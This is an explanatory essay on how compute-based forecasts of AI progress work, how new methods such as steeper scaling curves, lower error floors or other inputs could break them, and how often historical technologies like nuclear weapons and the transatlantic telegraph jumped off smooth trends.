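# New AI Paradigms, Sudden Jumps in Progress, and the Limits of Compute-Based Forecasts

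## What do compute-based forecasts assume, and what would count as a new paradigm?

A compute-based forecast estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability, based on how much calculation, or compute, developers can afford to put into it. Compute has grown steadily for more than a decade, and AI systems have improved along with it. The method works as long as the link between compute and ability holds. A new way of building AI could change that link. Writers often call such a change a "new paradigm", though they mean several different things by the phrase.

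### Training, compute and scaling laws

Nearly all leading AI systems use deep learning. A deep learning model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, or "weights". During training, the network processes examples, and a program measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Nobody writes out the rules that the network follows. In an image model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects.

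Most of today's models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Its distinctive feature is an "attention" mechanism, which calculates how much each piece of the input matters for interpreting the others. Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict successive pieces of an enormous body of text, mostly written by people. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with smaller, selected datasets and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use more compute per query.

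Researchers count training compute in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ of them.

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to the compute, data or number of weights used. The curves are roughly power laws, so each doubling of an input cuts the error by about the same fraction. If one doubling cuts the error by 5%, the next cuts what remains by about 5%. Because the pattern has held across several orders of magnitude, a developer can train small models and predict the error of a much larger one before paying to train it. But error at predicting text is not the same as ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the relationship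 between such measurable quantities and general intelligence as unclear.

### From compute to a date

A compute-based forecaster estimates how much compute a capability needs, extrapolates how much will be available each year, and finds the year when the supply meets the need. Estimating the need is the difficult part. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, the most influential forecast of this kind, based its estimate mainly on the computation done by the human brain. Other forecasters extrapolate the trend in performance on some test of ability.

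Extrapolating raw compute alone misses improvements in training methods, which let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, gives the standard picture, in which a better method shifts the whole curve of ability against training compute to the left. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain (or "compute-equivalent gain"), the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new one. Multiplying physical compute by this gain gives effective compute. A developer whose methods have become three times as efficient can train as though it had three times as many chips.

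*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past the human level, estimates the growth rate of effective compute from three factors. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows to about 2.5 times its previous level, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold increase per year. They call this figure conservative but warn that the true rate could be much larger or smaller, because the uncertainties also compound.

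More recent estimates agree with the hardware figure but are higher for the others. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that the cost of training frontier models is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and their training compute by a factor of 5. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. The newsletter's best guess for efficiency is a gain of about 10 times a year, which includes improvements in data and post-training as well as algorithms.

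| Yearly growth in | Genewein and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5× | 1.49× |
| Spending | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| Efficiency of methods | 3× | about 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |
| All three multiplied | 11.25×, rounded down to 10× | about 50× |

Suppose a capability needs a million times more effective compute than today's systems have. A million is 10^6, so if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the capability is six years away. The wait is the logarithm of the required growth divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth. If spending stopped rising and only hardware and algorithms improved, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year and the wait would be a little over nine years. If training compute grew 5 times a year and methods improved 10 times a year, effective compute would grow 50 times a year and the wait would be about three and a half years.

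Because this kind of forecast depends on the logarithm of the compute required, underestimating that requirement by a factor of a thousand makes the predicted date only three years too early. The error from a mistaken growth rate increases in proportion to the length of the forecast, and the efficiency rate is by far the least certain of the three. Across Epoch AI's interval for that rate, with training compute still growing 5 times a year, the millionfold wait ranges from six years down to two and a half. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the usual figure of 3 times a year comes from pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and finds 16 to 60 times a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. That range describes how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. The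 compute needed for a capability nobody has yet built may not be falling as fast.

### What has to hold

Compute-based forecasts assume, first, that training compute will keep growing. Extending the trend of fivefold yearly growth would make training runs about 3,000 times larger by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also cites forecasts that a 125-fold increase is possible by then without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. A forecaster who extends the trend to 2030 is therefore relying on growth well beyond what those forecasts cover.

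Multiplying the three factors also treats them as independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. Genewein and colleagues attribute the efficiency gains largely to many small changes that add up. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), reach nearly the opposite conclusion for language models between 2017 and 2023. They estimate by extrapolation that two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale: replacing LSTMs, an older network design that read text in sequence, with transformers, and later correcting the balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more when models are trained with more compute. Much of the apparently steady yearly improvement in algorithms may therefore come from running a few good ideas on ever more compute, in which case it would slow if growth in compute slowed.

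The most basic assumption is that AI ability is a function of effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes this assumption explicit. It measures ability by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The paper requires only that the function be differentiable. This is a mild mathematical condition, but it rules out jumps in the function, so ability can leap only if effective compute does. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that trend extrapolation in general assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. They still see merit in compute-based models, because these use measurable quantities and require forecasters to state assumptions that others can dispute.

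Some improvements do not fit into A. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, lists several in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), including training on human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, and the ability to handle images as well as text. It is unclear how much compute a new method saves when the old method could not do the same job with any amount of compute that anyone has tried.

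### Three meanings of "a new paradigm"

Sarma and colleagues divide much of expert opinion between "scaling maximalists", who expect present designs and more compute to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work), and "paradigm shift advocates", who think that more is needed. The advocates all expect AGI to come through deep learning, but some think better network architectures will be enough, while others think it will take much more radical departures from current methods. Another possibility is that something else will have to replace deep learning. These changes would affect a compute-based forecast quite differently, so it helps to separate them by what they would replace.

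The most modest proposal is a successor to the transformer. A transformer's attention mechanism compares every piece of the input with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the input's length. In designs such as Mamba and S4, computation grows only in proportion to the length. Such a network would still learn from the same text by gradually adjusting its weights, and would run on much the same chips. Researchers could fit a new scaling law to it within months, in the same units. Forecasters would have to revise the efficiency multiplier, perhaps greatly, but could keep the rest of their method.

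A successor to pretraining on human text would change what the system learns from. Genewein and colleagues mention pretraining by reinforcement learning, in which a system would learn from the results of its own actions from the start, and systems with an explicit internal model of the world. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of language models, has proposed a network that learns abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting text. All of these could still be deep neural networks, and training them would still use FLOP. But the existing scaling laws describe error at predicting text, which is a poor measure of a system that does something else. The scarce input might also change. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade, whereas a system that learned by acting would need good simulators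 or time in the physical world.

The third possibility is a successor to deep learning. Genewein and colleagues list as a potential obstacle to further progress the possibility that neither large pretrained networks nor stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, can produce AGI. They name spiking neurons, which communicate in pulses, and analog computing as directions that a more radical change might take. Analog machines calculate with physical quantities such as voltages, so FLOP are no longer a natural thing to count. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, is among those who doubt how far deep learning can go. If deep learning does fall short, the past decade's curves record the progress of a method that will not produce AGI, and extending them cannot predict when AGI will arrive.

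A system can be new in one of these respects and old in the others. A transformer trained entirely in simulation would keep the architecture but not learn from human text, while Mamba trained on internet text uses familiar data with a different architecture. Byrnes uses "paradigm shift" more narrowly, to mean an attempt to do something different rather than do the same thing more efficiently. On that view, a more efficient replacement for the transformer would hardly qualify, however large the gain.

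### Evolutions and shifts

Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the current paradigm from "paradigm shifts". They describe the current paradigm as pretraining large transformers on human data and then fine-tuning them, after which the weights stay fixed but the model can use extra reasoning and tools when it runs. They report a fairly broad consensus that this will not be enough for AGI, which they define as roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Evolutions are additions that large research communities are already pursuing on frontier models, such as longer working memory and learning that continues after release. Shifts are more dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures or training procedures, and Genewein and colleagues expect them mainly once the evolutions stop producing progress.

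Evolutions can matter a lot. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models that do not reason has risen by 6. Forecasters can see such changes under way and measure their early effects, but Genewein and colleagues consider true shifts "near impossible" to predict and call forecasts that reach beyond one "quite vacuous". Of the routes to more capable AI that they discuss, only continued scaling has a historical record that forecasters can fit a model to.

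Their distinction between a new paradigm and an evolution of the current one is hard to apply in borderline cases, partly because it depends on how many people are working on an idea as well as on what the idea is. They treat Mamba and S4 as evolutions, although both are new architectures, and they place world models in both categories. They count using reinforcement learning for pretraining as a paradigm shift, but they also note that training on artificial reinforcement learning tasks has begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. Human text could gradually lose its central place in training, with no identifiable year in which the paradigm changed.

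### Discontinuities

Whether a method is new is a separate question from whether progress jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases updated until 2020, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have suggested. It measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

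A paradigm shift need not produce a sudden jump in progress. AlexNet, a neural network, helped turn the field towards deep learning when it succeeded in a 2012 image-recognition contest. AI Impacts found that it did not cut the error rate by more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate would have, though it had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison. A new method may start out no better than the old one and overtake it slowly. Progress can also jump without a new method if someone suddenly spends far more than anyone had before.

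When a trend is this steep, measuring jumps in years of progress at the old rate makes large gains look small. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, even a moderate discontinuity of ten years would require a ten-billionfold gain. A method that made training a thousand times more efficient overnight would count as a jump of only three years, too small for AI Impacts to record, but it would cut the wait for the millionfold capability from six years to three.

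## How could a new method break such a forecast?

A scaling law describes one way of training. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), a fit holds only for a given family of network designs, mix of data and training recipe, because changing any of these changes the fitted constants. A forecaster who extends the curve assumes that later methods will either keep to it or depart from it at a steady rate. A new method could break that assumption in any of five ways, or in several at once. It could need less compute by a constant factor, gain more from each increase in compute, reach an accuracy that the old method never could, depend on something other than training compute, or improve faster once people start working on it.

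### The compute-equivalent gain

Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They searched published results for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement outperformed a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's gave a lower bound on the gain.

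*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) replaces the single number for a new method's gain with a function, f(C), because the gain may depend on scale. If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches its performance with C/f(C). For example, if f(10²⁴) is 5, a new-method model trained on 2 × 10²³ FLOP performs as well as an old-method model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP. When f(C) is below 1, the new method is worse at that scale.

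Given a fitted curve for each method, one can calculate f(C) by dividing the compute the old method needs to reach a chosen level of error by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level.

### A one-off gain in efficiency

In the simplest case, f(C) is a constant, G, and the new method needs G times less compute at every scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a network's weights. It is about 40% more compute-efficient than the usual procedure across the scales researchers have tried.

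If a capability needs N times today's effective compute, which grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is, as before, log N / log g years. A one-off gain reduces the requirement to N/G, so the wait becomes (log N − log G) / log g, and the gain saves

log G / log g years.

The time saved doesn't depend on N, so it is the same for near and distant capabilities, as long as the original wait was longer than the time saved. At tenfold yearly growth, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, a thousandfold gain saves three years and Muon's 1.4-fold gain saves less than two months. If effective compute grew 50-fold a year, the thousandfold gain would save only 1.8 years.

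These figures assume that the gain comes on top of everything the forecaster has already counted, but it may not. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes that developers have made to the transformer since 2017. When they reversed the changes one at a time, the four gains multiplied to a factor of 3.55, but reversing all four together made a difference of only a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run far worse than a Model T because the parts do not suit each other, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed. A new method may likewise make some earlier improvements useless. If a thousandfold gain cancelled a tenfold gain from older techniques, it would save two years instead of three.

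### A steeper scaling curve

A new method may also gain more from each increase in compute. Suppose that the two methods have the same floor, meaning the error that remains however much compute they use, and that the error above this floor follows a power law. It is A × C^(−a) for the old method and B × C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a. To match the old method at compute C, the new method needs an amount C′ such that

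B × C′^(−b) = A × C^(−a).

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b). Since f(C) is C divided by C′,

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b).

The gain therefore grows as C to the power 1 − a/b. With invented exponents of a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, that power is 0.2, so a 100,000-fold rise in compute multiplies the gain by ten.

A small difference in exponents matters because the curves are so shallow. Halving the error above the floor takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) puts this factor at roughly 90 for a widely used scaling law for language models. With the invented exponents, the factor is about 5,800 under the old method and about 1,000 under the new one.

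A method with a steeper curve can also perform worse at low compute. If the two invented methods performed equally at 10²¹ FLOP, the new one would be ten times as efficient at 10²⁶, but at 10¹⁸ it would need four times as much compute as the old one. A laboratory that tried it only on small models would probably drop it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses the term "compute-dependent" for advances that help greatly at high compute but help little or even do harm at low compute.

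Chen and colleagues report a real but modest case. They trained series of transformers on 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP each, tuning the settings separately for every design. In the best design, they copied the network's middle layers partway through training and then kept training the deeper network. Its gain over a standard transformer rose from 1.30 at the bottom of the compute range to 1.55 at the top. By the formula above, that corresponds to an exponent only about 4% larger. A run with more than ten times as much compute as the top of the range had slightly lower error than their curve predicted, and they project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute grew tenfold a year, that gain would save about five months. The result is also sensitive to tuning. When they gave another of their designs the standard transformer's settings, its advantage in slope disappeared.

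The gain can vary with scale without following a power law. For example, Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from correcting the balance between model size and training data. The formula gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, practically none at 10¹⁹, and 3.7 at about 10²², so tests near 10¹⁹ FLOP would have found nothing to correct.

A forecaster can account for a steeper curve by treating it as faster growth in compute. Training the new method with a given amount of compute is equivalent to training the old one with that amount raised to the power b/a, times a constant. With the invented exponents, b/a is 1.25, so fivefold annual growth in physical compute would be equivalent to about 7.5-fold growth with the old method. If nothing else were improving, every wait would shorten by a fifth, which saves more time for distant capabilities than for near ones.

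This extra growth lasts only while physical compute keeps growing. For this reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the usual model, in which capability equals algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T, is wrong. It suggests min(A, T) × T as an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. If T is 100, for example, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows too.

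Past trends in efficiency may therefore overstate future progress if compute stops growing, but they could also understate it. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes each level of compute as opening its own pool of possible improvements, and pools not yet reached could be much richer than the old ones.

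### A lower floor on error

With the floor included, a scaling law has the form

error = E + A × C^(−a),

where E is the floor. If a new method gets below the old method's E, no amount of compute lets the old method match it. The compute-equivalent gain is then undefined, as Gundlach and colleagues note, or informally infinite.

The gain becomes enormous well before that point. Suppose the old method gets 20% of questions wrong, its error rate can't go below a floor of 10%, and the error above that floor falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.1. To match a new method with an error rate of 12%, the old one would need about ten million times as much compute, because its error above the floor would have to fall to a fifth of its current level, and 5¹⁰ is about 9.8 million. Matching 11% would take ten billion times as much, and matching 9% would be impossible. A forecaster who extended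 the old curve without knowing about the floor would still predict a date for 9%.

Part of the lowest reachable error in predicting text comes from the text itself, since nobody can predict every next word, and no method can remove that part. The rest depends on the method. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on a fixed 200 million pieces of text and estimated the lowest error that each recipe could reach with unlimited compute. The limit was 3.43 for a single network made ever larger. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks lowered it to 3.34, and better settings for the individual networks lowered it further to 3.27. These limits are extrapolations, but repeating the single-network runs moved that estimate by at most 0.02, and an average of only three networks had a lower error than the single network's limit.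 A single network could match that result only with more text, so Kim and colleagues measure the gain in data. Their best recipe needs about a fifth as much text as the standard one.

Reinforcement learning may have similar limits too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves to the share of mathematics problems a model solves as training continues. The curves have separate parameters for the ceiling and for how quickly the model approaches it. Reducing the time chips spent idle got the model to much the same ceiling sooner. But calculating the network's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, and on the fitted curve no amount of extra training would have made up that difference.

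It can be hard to tell from the data whether a ceiling exists. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, with more compute than most researchers have, and that a law with no ceiling, in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute, also fits very well. A finite gain can also be a result of the choice of curve. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) leaves the floor out of its fitted curve so that any error, however low, corresponds to a finite amount of training. Some ceilings come from the test itself, since a score that cannot exceed 100% must flatten out even if the number of errors keeps halving.

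### Dependence on another input

A limit on what compute can achieve is often a shortage of something else. The widely used scaling law mentioned above, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, gives a language model's error as

1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training text. With a trillion pieces of text, the last term is 0.18 however large the network becomes, so the error cannot fall below 1.87. Ordinary compute-based forecasts assume that data will grow along with compute. According to Kim and colleagues, however, the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute that developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold.

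Suppose a method that learned by acting needed a thousand times more compute and a thousand times more experience than developers have today. If compute grew tenfold a year and experience doubled, the compute would be ready in three years and the experience in about ten. When every input is essential, developers have to wait for the slowest one, so making this method more compute-efficient would not bring the date forward.

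A forecast based on training compute alone can also give too late a date if another input can substitute for training compute, as extra compute per answer does in reasoning models. Suppose, again for illustration, that a hundredfold increase in compute per answer had the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute. A developer who used a million times more compute on an important question would get the benefit of a thousandfold larger training run as soon as the chips were available. That is equivalent to three years of progress if training compute grows tenfold a year.

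Such substitution has limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

### A faster rate of later improvement

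A new method might start out no better than the old one but have more room for improvement. If effective compute then grew by a factor of h a year instead of g, the wait for an N-fold increase would fall from log N / log g years to log N / log h. For illustration, suppose g is 10 and h is 30. The wait for a thousandfold increase falls from three years to about two, and the wait for a millionfold increase falls from six years to about four. A one-off gain would save the same number of years in both cases.

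The new method could even start far behind. If it initially needed 100 times as much compute as the old one, but its efficiency relative to the old one tripled every year, it would catch up in a little over four years. The overall trend would then become steeper, without a sudden jump.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, models an acceleration as a straight line with a single bend. When it included the sparse data from before 2023, it found a possible acceleration of about 1.7 times in mid-2024.

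If AI systems help to improve AI, the rate of progress may keep changing. Cunningham and colleagues study when progress in algorithms would speed itself up, even if compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. In their framework, this happens if a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of further improvements by more than 1%, counting both the direct effect and the effect of more capable AI on research. They calculate that to reach this threshold, each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9%, and rising, since coding agents appeared. A new method could push progress past the threshold if it were unusually good at research, even if it were ordinary at everything else.

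The speed-up might not last. If a system depends on two processes and AI can improve only one, the other eventually limits further gains. When each accounts for half the compute, even cutting one's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency.

### Which breaks a standard model can absorb

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a simple version of the standard model:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b.

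Here k is the slope, and b rises as methods improve.

| Kind of break | Effect in the standard model | What the forecaster has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | b rises once, by k × log G | Change b |
| Steeper curve | k rises | Change k, and let the efficiency gain depend on compute |
| Lower floor | None, because the equation has no floor | Use a model with a separate limit for each method |
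| Another input | None, because training compute is the only input | Add the input, with its own growth rate |
| Faster later improvement | b rises faster after some date | Change the rate, or model the feedback if progress speeds itself up |

Even a break that fits the equation is hard to identify from past data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes all progress in methods to b and estimates the slope k from families of models that share a training recipe. In one version of the analysis, a family with a slope of 0.20 implied that the compute needed for a given capability was falling threefold a year, while a family with a slope of 0.12 implied twentyfold. A more direct comparison, between models of similar capability released at different times, gave estimates from twofold to 400-fold. There were too few frontier models trained on very different amounts of compute to test whether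 k itself had changed.

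## How often have other technologies jumped off a smooth trend?

Knowing how often other technologies have suddenly departed from their trends can help us judge how likely AI is to do so. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct, and found large, clear jumps in 12 of them. How useful that figure is for AI depends on how the researchers chose their cases, what they measured and how they defined a jump.

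### How the researchers looked for jumps

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected these by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty to readers, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. For each case they looked for historical data on something the technology should have improved, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day with a cotton gin. They dropped many suggestions for lack of usable data, and never finished investigating about fifty. They also left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

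They measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate, less the years that had actually passed. On an exponential trend, where the record multiplies by a constant factor each year, the formula is

size of jump = log(new record / old record) / log(yearly growth factor) − years since the old record.

Because of the subtraction, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a jump.

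The researchers chose the curves by judgement. They treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases. When progress suddenly sped up, they kept using the old rate until a second fast advance confirmed the new one.

A "robust" jump is one that a researcher judged to lie clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Only 14 of the 39 large jumps, those worth at least a hundred years, passed this test. The cotton records, for example, are so sparse that missing data could easily explain two apparent jumps of more than a thousand years each, from obscure gins in 1747 and 1788.

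### Ten large, robust jumps

Ten events caused these 14 jumps, since one event can affect several measures. Grace (2020) discusses possible explanations for each of them in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Likely factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Start of a rapid series of taller pyramids |
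| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Electrical signals in place of ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | A better cable, after years of fundraising |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Military demand for extreme range |
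| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft at last had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 | Heavy demand and a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | New physics and very large spending |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 | Rockets at last had the range |
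| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

On average, each trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years. These jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend. Another 53 events caused smaller or less clear jumps.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The Fat Man bomb of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. The earlier fourfold gain amounts to one doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, so these rounded figures put the bomb some 5,600 years ahead of the trend. Using more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates a jump of about 7,000 years on an exponential trend and more than 3,000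 on a linear one. It attributes the jump mainly to nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones.

Nuclear weapons did not clearly improve on conventional explosives in energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs the United States had made by 1946 raises the figure to $111,000. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate, another common explosive, cost about $5,600 for the same energy. The comparison is rough, partly because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear ones cover the whole weapon.

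AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. Cost-effectiveness would then improve more steadily than energy per weight. But weight also matters a great deal if one aircraft has to carry the bomb, so a forecaster who had tracked only energy per dollar would have missed what made nuclear weapons important.

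The nuclear jump also involved a sudden rise in spending. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that nuclear weapons were already worth building when people discovered they were feasible. The United States therefore had no reason to start small and increase its spending gradually.

The size of the telegraph's jump depends even more on the choice of measure. Before 1858, the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a message between New York and London. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates the 2,085-year jump for a 140-character message, a length it chose somewhat arbitrarily. The first cable took about 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after six weeks, and eight years passed before a permanent one replaced it. Telegraphs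 already worked on land, but a measure of Atlantic crossings alone leaves out that progress.

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Between their discovery in 1911 and 1986, the record for that temperature rose from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to just under 30, roughly the limit that theory then allowed. In 1986 a new ceramic reached 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a related one reached 93. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, which put progress about 140 years ahead of the trend.

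The rate of progress then rose to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace found a similar pattern elsewhere. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should also expect faster progress, at least for a while.

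Faster progress can also stop. AI Impacts counts a 27-year plateau in superconducting temperature, starting in 1988. The land speed record also plateaued for 27 years, from 1970, and the record for the tallest structure stood for 46 years from 1963. A forecaster who extends a trend can therefore predict an advance too early as well as too late.

### New technologies that stayed near the trend

Some famous advances jumped less than ten years ahead of the trend. One was optical fibre, which replaced electrical signals in copper cables with light. A standard measure of telecommunications performance is a system's data rate multiplied by the distance it can carry the data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds that fibre was a jump of 27 years if this measure had been growing exponentially, but no jump if it had been following a "double exponential", in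 which the logarithm of performance grows exponentially. The researchers preferred the double exponential because it fitted the data from 1840 to 2015 better. They also estimated that early fibre was at most about twice as good as the best copper cable of the time, a gain worth about six years. According to a note added in 2023, the analysis contains uncorrected errors, though the researchers think these probably don't affect the overall conclusion.

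Particle accelerators use electromagnetic fields to drive charged particles to very high speeds. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) measured the energy of the particles, the energy available in their collisions, and their Lorentz factor, a ratio that rises as they approach the speed of light. Each measure followed a single exponential trend, with no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

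In AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends*, the largest departure from the trend in US syphilis deaths was equal to only five years of progress, although penicillin is widely credited with a steep fall in the disease. That departure came in about 1940, before penicillin was widely available. In June 1942, there was still only enough American penicillin for ten patients. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the largest change in any one year was equal to about four years of earlier progress. The data on cases begin only in 1941, so the earlier trend is uncertain.

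Penicillin's main advantage was that patients could tolerate it. The previous treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90% of those who completed it, but it took about a year, had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days. The earlier treatment was itself an improvement on mercury, the usual treatment before 1910, which killed many patients and may not have worked. The researchers found no good data on the full burden of treatment, so they could not rule out a sudden jump in that measure.

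### Features, thresholds and spending

AI Impacts separated "features" of a technology, such as the size of a ship, from measures that come closer to its purpose, such as the cotton one worker can clean in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress each, including two large ones. Eight technical features, such as the intensity of artificial light, averaged one jump each. The six measures of product performance averaged a third of a jump each, none of them large.

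An engineer can greatly improve one feature by giving up others. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, sent its shells about 25 miles into the air. The previous record Grace could find was about one mile. But the gun fired a small payload, could hit only a target as large as a city, and needed frequent replacement barrels. Grace suggests that armies could have built something similar earlier but had no good reason to. The gun probably improved on earlier artillery much less in overall military value than in altitude.

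There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this difference. Six performance measures is a small sample, and jumps in an overall measure may be harder to detect because the data are worse. People may also be better at suggesting technologies whose individual features jumped.

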